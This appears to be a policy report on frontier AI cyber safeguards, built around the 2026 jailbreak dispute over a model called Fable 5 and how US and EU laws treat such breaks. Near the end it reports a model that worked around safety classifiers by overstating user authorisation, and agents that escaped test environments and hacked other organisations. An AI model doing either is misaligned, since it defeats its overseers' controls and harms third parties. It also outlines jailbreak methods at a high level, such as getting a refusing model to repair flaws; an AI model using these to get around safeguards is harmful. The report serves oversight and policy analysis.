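Taking a model offline can be much faster than fixing it, but this option supports a safety case only if the developer says when it would use it. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw vetted access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, but that clause does not commit it to doing so.

Withdrawing only the dangerous capability may be impossible. If a jailbreak hides cyber requests from the classifier, the developer can't block them selectively. It would have to move all users to an older model, including those who never make cyber requests. Defenders might lose the newer model in the middle of an attack. Businesses that had built products on it would suffer most, as Anthropic's customers found when the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 in June.

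Because withdrawal is expensive, a company will be tempted to wait for more evidence. It can reduce that temptation by specifying in advance what would trigger withdrawal and giving the decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on sales. It should also rehearse the switch to a fallback model, so customers know which model they would be using.

Attackers keep whatever they obtained from a model before it was withdrawn, such as a finished exploit. A deadline for withdrawal therefore limits how many attacks follow from one jailbreak, but doesn't prevent the first. If a single attack would be unacceptable, the developer has to prevent access from the start.

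### Not releasing

OpenAI delayed Astra in August 2026 after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported, and released it the following month. Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, then released Fable 5 in June. Both developers held back a model until they judged their safeguards good enough, so it would be useful to publish the test that the new safeguards had to pass.

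A customer's jailbreak cannot refute the claim that outsiders have no access to the model. That claim depends on the developer's security, since thieves could steal the weights and staff could misuse the model.

The main drawback of withholding a model is that flaws remain in software that people rely on. Mythos Preview found one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 in the core of another popular operating system. If the developers had kept these models entirely to themselves, attackers might have found some of the flaws first. But this supports vetted access more than public release, because the models found these flaws while the public had no access to either model.

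### When no fix can reach the model

All these options work only if the developer controls the model. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, gives up that control by releasing it. The developer can publish a corrected version, but attackers have no reason to install it.

In May 2026, FAR.AI tested one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that the model refused every harmful request they made directly. But three attacks that needed little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of effort. The quickest was a jailbreak someone had posted on social media for DeepSeek's previous model, which worked unchanged.

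Struppek and colleagues ran the tests on DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have blocked the old jailbreak but evidently hadn't. It can't block anything on downloaded copies. An attacker with the weights may not need a jailbreak, because further training can often remove a model's refusals easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

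The developer of an open-weight model therefore can't keep a promise to respond rapidly, ban users or withdraw access. It can honestly claim only that the model is safe enough without safeguards. In the worked example, the risk from the model without safeguards is far above the threshold, so the developer couldn't publish the weights however well the model refused requests. The risk estimate also has to allow for future tools, because people will go on improving the copies for years.

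The developer can still stage the release by offering the model online before publishing the weights, but this reduces risk only if a bad test result in the meantime can stop the weights from being published. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and its US counterpart reported in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and that it completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts. Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

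### Whether open models make strict safeguards pointless

Uren argues that ordinary hacking no longer requires the best models, and that the Addis Ababa hacker could now automate just as much with a free model on a local computer. He calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on improving computer security.

Recent attacks partly support this. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It largely blamed widely available hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Open models also cost far less to run. AISI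 estimated that one long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who needs only the help an open model can give has little reason to spend hours jailbreaking a better-defended model.

But the strongest capabilities are not yet openly available. AISI found in July that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry more recently estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, is six to seven months behind. The gap can be much wider on the hardest tasks. Kimi K3 gained full control of the target in none of 41 exploit-writing tests, while the most capable closed models did so in 20 on average.

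Closed models have also improved since then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into a better-defended simulated network in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Safeguards on the Astra models therefore restrict access to a capability that attackers may not be able to get elsewhere. The trade in illegally resold access suggests the same, although some buyers may only want to avoid running their own hardware.

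The lead can disappear sooner than the averages suggest. AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulated attack on a weakly defended network. By July, Kimi K3 had also completed it once. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April.

Uren's argument is therefore strongest against blocking requests that open models already answer well, since this inconveniences defenders and barely slows attackers. For more advanced capabilities, strict safeguards can delay attackers by months, and defenders can use that time to fix their software. A developer should date any claim that rests on this delay, name the capability and the open models it tested for comparison, and repeat the test whenever a stronger open model appears. Once an open model can do the same work, the developer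 should stop counting the delay as a benefit of its safeguards, even if total risk then exceeds its fixed threshold.

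## How the launch claims for Claude Fable 5 fared

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and took it offline three days later, after the US government restricted it over a reported jailbreak. The company's best-known claim, that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak, was still true at that point, but it didn't prevent the restriction because the officials weren't asking whether the jailbreak was universal.

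### The claims of 9 June

In its launch post, Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model it had "made safe for general use". In April it had said it hoped to release such models widely once its safeguards could "reliably prevent misuse", and it now called those safeguards "robust enough for a general release". As evidence, it reported that nobody in the bounty had found a universal jailbreak in "over 1,000 hours of testing". Outside red teams hadn't found one for long tasks either, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. Anthropic added that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could stop them before anyone used them at scale.

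Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published the same day, is more precise and less reassuring. Participants in the public bounty attacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's. They made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believed took "on the order of 1,000 hours". The launch post reported this rough estimate as "over 1,000 hours".

A separate private bounty on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none successful. If each took as long as an attempt in the public contest, the submissions took about 20 hours in total. That would be enough only to rule out discoveries more frequent than roughly one every seven hours. Participants in both contests also lacked some advantages real attackers have, such as automated access to the model.

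The UK AI Security Institute tested the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, it had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one. The institute was still working on the jailbreak when Fable 5 went on sale, and it warned against comparing these times with its results for other models.

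Most readers of the launch post would not have realized which model the bounty had tested. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that Fable 5 itself had undergone the 1,000 hours of testing.

### Three days online

Soon after the launch, Pliny the Liberator, the jailbreaker who had announced a break of OpenAI's gpt-oss the year before, posted screenshots of Fable 5 discussing hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that a true jailbreak would have to get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. In Anthropic's view, Pliny had only bypassed the model's own refusals, and the separate classifiers still worked.

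That definition was stricter than the one in the launch post, where Anthropic used "jailbreaking" for any attempt to bypass the safeguards. The public mostly kept to the looser meaning. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, had meanwhile run a more methodical test. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, to review the researchers' report. Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that they used open-source programs with known flaws and new programs with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. The researchers still got it to repair the flaws, then manually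 turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. A model has to locate a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could learn something from the result. Anthropic later disclosed that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The finding reached the White House quickly. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the government's response to a phone call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. A source told Reuters that Jassy was one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns that week (The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, 2026).

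At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The law firm Steptoe explains that, under export rules, giving a foreign national access inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who was sending Fable 5 a message every minute to see when it would stop, lost access at 9:59 pm. That was less than five hours after the directive arrived, which gives developers a precedent if they want to promise a deadline for withdrawing a model.

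### The government's case and the objections to it

The directive gave no details of the security concern. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave a fuller account the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way past the barriers between Fable 5 and the cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly" and would lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. He also rejected the idea that a bypass could be minor if it let people operate a cyberweapon.

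In its own statement, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic didn't mention a request to fix anything. The two accounts leave it unclear whether Anthropic had a fair chance to repair the safeguards first, though they don't directly contradict each other.

Jailbreaks may not have been the government's only reason. The news outlet Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said officials hadn't raised the suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak. If it was a major reason, better wording in the launch post would have made little difference.

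Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes the best case for the government's concern. Anthropic itself had decided that the model was too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards. If people could easily bypass those safeguards, the public version would be dangerous too. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on whether Amazon's method gave access to the abilities that made the unguarded model too dangerous.

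Moussouris thought it plainly hadn't. She argued that repairing flaws and testing the repairs is the most useful thing an AI model can do for defenders, and that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris said she was apparently the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of what defenders need than of what Amazon found.

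Anthropic ran more informative tests. It gave the same task to other models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. This is strong evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the same method could have extracted from Fable 5 on harder programs. Anthropic says the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but doesn't say which harder targets it tried.

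### The retrained classifier and the safety margin

The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passed the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases Fable 5 might give information too vague to help an attacker. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more.

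Anthropic reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Because this praise also covered the old safeguards, which had just led the government to restrict the model, it is weak evidence of how much the new classifier reduced the risk. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* objected that a filter tuned to one known technique does nothing about undiscovered techniques.

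Moussouris had predicted that any attempt at a fix would only weaken the model for defence. Anthropic did block the technique, but the fix also made the model less useful to defenders. In July, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

In Anthropic's view, Amazon had got only into its safety margin of probably innocent requests, without reaching the dangerous behaviour beyond it. At the start of July, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should block:

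| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests; writing exploits; finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a margin |
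| Benign | Repairing simple or known flaws; debugging | Allow, apart from mistaken blocks |

Amazon's results fall into three of these categories. Repairing the code was benign and locating the flaws was low-risk, but writing the exploit looks high-risk. Anthropic treats the whole episode as minor because other models could write the same exploit. That is a reasonable judgement about harm, but the list's exception for abilities that other models share applies only to finding flaws. A strict reader could therefore count the exploit as a narrow harmful jailbreak.

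Even a useful margin makes public claims hard to judge unless the developer publishes the boundary first. In the system card, Anthropic said its blocks covered dual-use activities, but it didn't separate high-risk from low-risk ones. A list that did so came about three weeks later, so on 12 June an outsider who heard that someone had bypassed the safeguards couldn't tell whether the bypass had reached anything dangerous.

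### The launch sentences, one by one

The table covers claims from the launch post and the system card.

| Claim | How it fared |
|---|---|
| The bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours | True, but the hours were an estimate and the target was mainly Opus 4.8 |
| The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one | True, though the post left out how quickly |
| Complete prevention is probably impossible | Nothing contradicted it |
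| Fable 5 resists jailbreaks better than Anthropic's earlier public models | Well supported |
| Fable 5 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 | Survived Amazon's report |
| Breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult" | Disputed |
| The classifiers should survive several days of attack by top experts | Depends on what counts as surviving |
| Remaining jailbreaks will be slow and costly enough to catch in time | Too vague to settle |
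| The safeguards are robust enough for a general release | Disputed, with no stated threshold to decide it |

The comparison with earlier models has the best evidence. In Anthropic's own tests, an automated attacker completed 73% of a set of short cyber tasks on Opus 4.7, 57% on Opus 4.8 and 5% on Fable 5. 0DIN (2026), a bug-bounty company, counted 130 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The shutdown cut 0DIN's testing of Fable 5 short, so 11 is a minimum, but the gap is large.

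On 12 June, Anthropic extended the comparison to every model any company had deployed. There was much less evidence for this claim. One unnamed outside partner had rated Fable 5's cyber safeguards the most robust of any model it tested, but Anthropic didn't say which competitors' models the partner had tested.

The claim about Opus 4.8 was the best worded, because it names a baseline that anyone can use. A red teamer can refute it by getting Fable 5 to do something in cybersecurity that Opus 4.8 can't. Amazon's researchers had a bypass but didn't show this. The claim still needed more support than Anthropic gave it at launch. It was based on tests where the classifiers caught nearly everything, but nobody was trying to evade them.

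Only the claim about several days gives even a rough time, and the system card contains evidence for and against it. The UK AI Security Institute had needed only a few hours to find a jailbreak, so the claim was already false if any jailbreak counts as a failure. If only reliable help with a complete attack counts, the safeguards had held for more than two days and the test wasn't over. Anthropic could have avoided the ambiguity by saying which kind of task it meant.

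The phrase "slow and costly" has the same defect. Amazon's bypass was apparently easy but produced little of value, so Anthropic could say it was outside the claim. Anthropic also didn't say in its timeline whether its monitoring had noticed Amazon's tests. That information would have been useful evidence about whether the monitoring could catch a jailbreak in time.

### How "narrow" and "universal" carried the dispute

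Between 9 and 30 June, Anthropic described what counts as a universal jailbreak in four ways. In a footnote to the launch post, it was a method that lets someone use the model "as if its safeguards were not present". In the system card, it had to unlock "most or all cyber tasks", in the 12 June statement "a wide range of cyber capabilities", and on 30 June "an entire class of harmful behaviors". The last two descriptions are much easier to meet than the first two.

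The UK AI Security Institute's early jailbreak got the model to answer single questions in more than one area of hacking, so some people would have called it universal on the first day. Anthropic's launch sentence about outside red teams covered only long tasks that the model carries out as an agent. It was accurate, but a reader who missed that qualification would have thought the safeguards had done better than they had.

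The word "narrow" was also unclear, because Amazon's method got only one kind of work out of Fable 5 but had a fairly broad range of targets. It worked on several programs and would presumably have worked on others. Anthropic emphasised the small range of tasks. Sacks was worried that an outsider had got past a safeguard on a dangerous model at all, which is a separate issue from how narrow the method was.

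Both sides therefore argued over how to classify the method, when they could have tested how much it added to an attacker's abilities. That test would have required problems that Mythos 5 could solve and Opus 4.8 couldn't.

### What a severity level or a response time would have changed

Anthropic's July draft of a severity scale gives the lowest level to a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools. If Anthropic and the government had agreed on a scale like this before launch, officials could have tested a few weaker models on Amazon's sample programs and probably learned within a day whether the jailbreak qualified for that level. If the method had then worked on one of the harder problems, Anthropic would have had to accept a higher level, even if it considered the method narrow.

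A promised response time would have helped settle who refused what. In the system card, Anthropic promised only to "move quickly", and only if somebody found a public universal jailbreak. Amazon's finding didn't qualify, so no promise covered it. The 18 days between the directive and the end of the controls don't measure how fast Anthropic can repair a classifier, because they include negotiations and government testing.

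Anthropic could have promised to grade any bypass reported by a government within one day, and to block any bypass above the lowest grade within ten days. It would have had to send officials the grade and the reasons for it. Sacks could have cited a missed deadline as a broken promise, and critics could have checked the tests behind a decision to give the bypass the lowest grade.

The government might have acted anyway. Senator Mark Warner, who supports some export controls on AI, questioned whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had influenced the order. A published standard can't prevent hostility from influencing such a decision, but officials who stop a release would at least have to say which part of the standard the developer had failed to meet, or admit that they had another reason.

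### Later changes to the safeguards

The system that Anthropic described on 9 June no longer exists, because a retrained cyber classifier has replaced the one that the UK AI Security Institute tested before launch. FAR.AI's clean result from July probably applies to the retrained version, since the public couldn't use Fable 5 between 12 June and 1 July.

On 7 August, Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards, which had also been flagging harmless questions about symptoms and lab results. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new classifier sent about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research.

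This change affects the broader claim that Fable 5's safeguards were robust enough for release, but not the 1,000-hour claim, which concerned cyber safeguards. In June, Anthropic made the broader claim about a model that answered hardly any biology questions. The August version has a smaller safety margin, so an attacker may not have to disguise a dangerous request as heavily. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no figures on how well the classifier resists jailbreaks. The change may well have been right, since the old classifier turned away many patients and students, but it still needed its own red-team results.

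The baseline also changed, because by August Fable 5 was sending blocked biology questions to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. A developer that claims its model adds nothing beyond what the fallback model provides has to repeat the comparison when it changes the fallback.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). By then Anthropic was loosening the 30-day retention rule, which was part of its original defence against jailbreaks.

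The new system card also described a kind of failure that the bounty hunters hadn't been looking for. In rare cases during Anthropic's internal use, Mythos 5.1 itself worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a related behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. The June claims were about people trying to trick the safeguards, and a thousand more hours of that testing might never have revealed a model that worked around them without being asked.

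## How regulators and auditors should read safeguard claims

The US government restricted Fable 5 under export rules. Under the AI laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, a public jailbreak usually isn't a reportable incident. It can still get a developer into legal trouble if it shows that the developer broke its own published framework or misled people about its safeguards. Whether it shows either depends largely on how the developer worded its claims.

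| Law | Must the developer report a jailbreak? | Could it show a breach of duty? | Could it show a misleading statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Only if catastrophic harm follows | Yes, if the developer's framework contains a promise specific enough to break | Yes, unless the statement was honest and reasonable |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Only if catastrophic harm follows | As in California, but the framework must go into detail | As in California |
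| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Only if catastrophic harm follows | As in California, from 2028, with a yearly audit | As in California |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Only if serious harm follows | Yes, as evidence that the developer didn't reduce risk enough | Mainly in answers to the Commission |

### What counts as an incident in California

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

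Three of the four kinds of incident the law recognises require actual harm: a catastrophe that the model contributed to, a loss of control that hurts someone, and theft of or tampering with the weights that hurts someone. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single event. A jailbreak that has harmed nobody therefore doesn't qualify, and neither does one that leads to a $10 million ransomware attack.

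Only the fourth kind applies even if no one is harmed. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around its safety classifiers are closer to this than any user's jailbreak is.

California's lawmakers deliberately narrowed the definition. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. Amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

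The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons only if that help is expert-level, and it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who directs a jailbroken model step by step is arguably supervising it, while one who gives it a vague instruction and leaves it to run arguably isn't. The definition therefore covers attacks by largely independent agents more clearly than attacks in which a model assists a skilled hacker.

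The definition also excludes information that people can already get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can cite a textbook to claim this exclusion, but not a rival's chatbot. Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5, that other public models could find the same flaws, wouldn't qualify. Anthropic could still argue that such minor flaws posed no catastrophic risk.

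### When a jailbreak shows that a developer broke its framework

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company reduces catastrophic risk, uses outsiders to test whether its measures work, and responds to critical incidents. But the law doesn't set a minimum strength for safeguards, so each company largely writes the standard that the state's attorney general will hold it to.

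OpenAI's framework shows how difficult enforcement could be. In the passage that METR quotes, OpenAI requires "robust and effective safeguards that sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a highly capable model. The UK AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of testing, so the attorney general could argue that they weren't robust. OpenAI could answer that the word describes the whole system, including account bans and rapid fixes, and that severe harm remained unlikely. Neither side could point to a number that would settle the dispute. If OpenAI had promised to fix every reported universal jailbreak within four days, the attorney general could check compliance by comparing the date of each report with the date of its fix.

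A company may also be able to weaken its safeguards without publishing a new safety report. SB 53 requires a report for each new or "substantially modified" model, but developers decide in their own frameworks which modifications are substantial. The law also defines a model by its training, so a separate classifier may not count as part of the model. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August, for example, it may have had no duty under this rule to publish new test results. A regulator reading a system card should therefore ask which safeguards have changed since the card's date.

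### When a broken safeguard makes a statement misleading

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A jailbreak discovered after launch is therefore weak evidence of a violation by itself. What the company knew when it made the claim matters more.

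Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 is a useful test because Anthropic made its 1,000-hour claim there without saying that the bounty had mostly targeted an older model. A prosecutor could call this misleading, but Anthropic disclosed the older model in the system card it published that day, which is good evidence that it wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The prosecutor would also have to show that the claim concerned catastrophic risk as the law defines it and that the omission was material.

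OpenAI wrote in the summary of its GPT-5.6 card that safeguards "will still stop the model from allowing severe harm", and this is the sentence in the card most open to challenge as misleading. OpenAI reported in the same document that the institute had repeatedly broken the safeguards, so a reader who finished it would have known. If OpenAI had known about the breaks and published only the summary, its defence would have been much weaker. The rule on misleading statements therefore gives companies a reason to publish bad results.

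### What New York and Illinois add

New York almost made some jailbreaks reportable. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* says the original RAISE Act covered events that gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk, including through "failure of safeguards, or improper use". The National Law Review also lists critical failures of technical controls among the covered events. A universal jailbreak that unlocked help with biological weapons would probably have qualified.

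Lawmakers later replaced much of that text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version, published in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original and uses the same four kinds of incident as California's SB 53.

New York is still stricter in some ways. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, and that period can start as soon as it knows enough to reasonably believe one has occurred, so a slow internal review doesn't extend the deadline. The framework has to describe the company's methods "in detail". Penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation. From 2028, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will report each year on incidents and on any changes the law needs, so it could recommend restoring the wider definition.

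Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law's main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material departures from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

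The audit covers one whole section of the Act, which contains both the duty to follow the framework and the ban on misleading statements. An auditor will therefore have to compare a company's public claims about its safeguards with its internal evidence. For GPT-5.6, this would mean comparing the system card with the fuller safeguards report that OpenAI kept private.

The Act doesn't require the auditor to attack the safeguards, so a developer could write a weak framework, follow it perfectly and pass. The auditor could confirm that red-teaming took place without learning that a competent attacker can break the safeguards in an afternoon. Regulators should read a clean audit as evidence that the developer did what it promised, and look elsewhere for evidence that this was enough.

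### Europe's rules and the planned investigations

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. It defines serious incidents by their consequences, such as a death or serious damage to property, so a jailbreak that has harmed nobody normally does not count as one.

Developers can sign the Act's Code of Practice to show how they will comply. Its safety and security chapter calls for safeguards that are robust to attacks such as jailbreaking. A public jailbreak is therefore more direct evidence of a breach in Europe than in California, where the developer chooses the standard. But the Code doesn't specify how long a safeguard must last, so a single jailbreak wouldn't be enough to establish a breach.

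The Code also requires measurable risk levels. Under the measure that METR quotes, companies must define these levels by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. A developer could comply with a level such as "can write exploits for well-defended systems" without stating how much risk remains with its safeguards in place.

Unlike California's law, the Act has no general ban on misleading public statements about AI risk, but the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales for answering its information requests misleadingly. For a company with yearly sales of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

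The Commission's first cases will probably concern escaped AI agents rather than jailbreaks. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. So far it had only requested information from the companies and was assessing their replies. The investigations would concern AI agents that broke out of testing environments during the summer and hacked other organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the inquiry as the first test of the rules.

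Its outcome could still affect safeguard claims. The Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents, as Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission wins this argument, it may also be able to examine how a developer responded to jailbreaks that testers found before launch, such as those the UK AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.6.

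### Why Fable 5 came down and GPT-5.6 went out

The two American launches of summer 2026 had nearly opposite results. The US government forced Fable 5 offline over a disputed narrow jailbreak. Nine days after the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, and its system card disclosed universal jailbreaks.

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who broke the safeguards | Researchers at Amazon | UK AI Security Institute |
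| What the break unlocked | One kind of coding task | Many kinds of cyber misuse, including long tasks |
| Evidence of added ability | None beyond other public models | Hacking skills apparently intact |
| Main reason to consider the model safe | Its safeguards | Its limited abilities, plus its safeguards |
| What the developer could do first | Disputed | Several rounds of fixes before launch |
| Result | Offline from 12 June to 1 July | General release |

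US officials were familiar with Fable 5's safeguards before the dispute. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) lists the US government among those who helped to red-team them before launch, for "thousands of hours in total". The order that followed was the first known use of export controls of this kind, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

The US government's role in GPT-5.6 is much less clear. In describing how outsiders tested the safeguards, OpenAI names the UK AI Security Institute and mentions four private organisations, but no US agency. There may have been private discussions, but a reader of the card can't tell whether US officials saw the British results before launch or had any objection.

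One possible explanation is that the government cared more about which model the safeguards protected than about how broad the jailbreak was. A narrow jailbreak that gets past the main safeguard on a Mythos-class model could be worse than a broad jailbreak of the weaker GPT-5.6. But nobody has shown publicly that Amazon's method gave users access to the abilities that made Mythos dangerous.

Worry about China's access to Mythos may also have mattered. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, wrote that the jailbreak report reportedly prompted it. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, and other developers can't tell from the two cases which safeguard breaks would block a launch.

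### Three rules for responding to a break

People who argue about these cases tend to rely on one of three rules. A regulator could halt a deployment after any serious break, only if the break gives attackers real added capability, or only if the developer fails to respond as promised.

Halting deployment after any serious break is a rule that is easy to understand and doesn't depend on the developer's own assessment of the damage. In the summer's cases, it would have stopped GPT-5.6, and also Fable 5 if a narrow jailbreak counts as serious. Anthropic warned in June that this standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company has an interest in saying so, but the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it had tested, which supports the prediction. Someone who thinks such models shouldn't be public at all may see a halt as an advantage.

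A bigger problem is that the rule discourages testing. Suppose each round of red-teaming has a 50% chance of finding a serious break. Even if two companies' models are equally safe, the company that runs one round has an even chance of keeping its launch date, while the one that runs ten has about one chance in a thousand.

The capability rule would have nearly reversed how the two models were treated. Weaker public models could do what Amazon got from Fable 5, so Fable 5 would have stayed online unless tests on harder problems showed otherwise. The breaks of GPT-5.6 are more worrying because, according to OpenAI, the institute's jailbreaks "appeared to preserve the model's capabilities" on public hacking benchmarks.

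How much those capabilities add depends on the model used for comparison. The security company Irregular found GPT-5.6 Sol about as good as, or slightly better than, GPT-5.5 at offensive hacking. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges that involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws, and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205. The UK AI Security Institute found a wider gap in its simulated attack on a corporate network, which Sol completed in seven of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. But an attacker would have to jailbreak GPT-5.5 as well, so the fairer comparison is with models that people can use freely. The open model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack of this kind once in ten attempts. On that evidence, a working jailbreak of Sol added real capability, at least against weakly defended networks.

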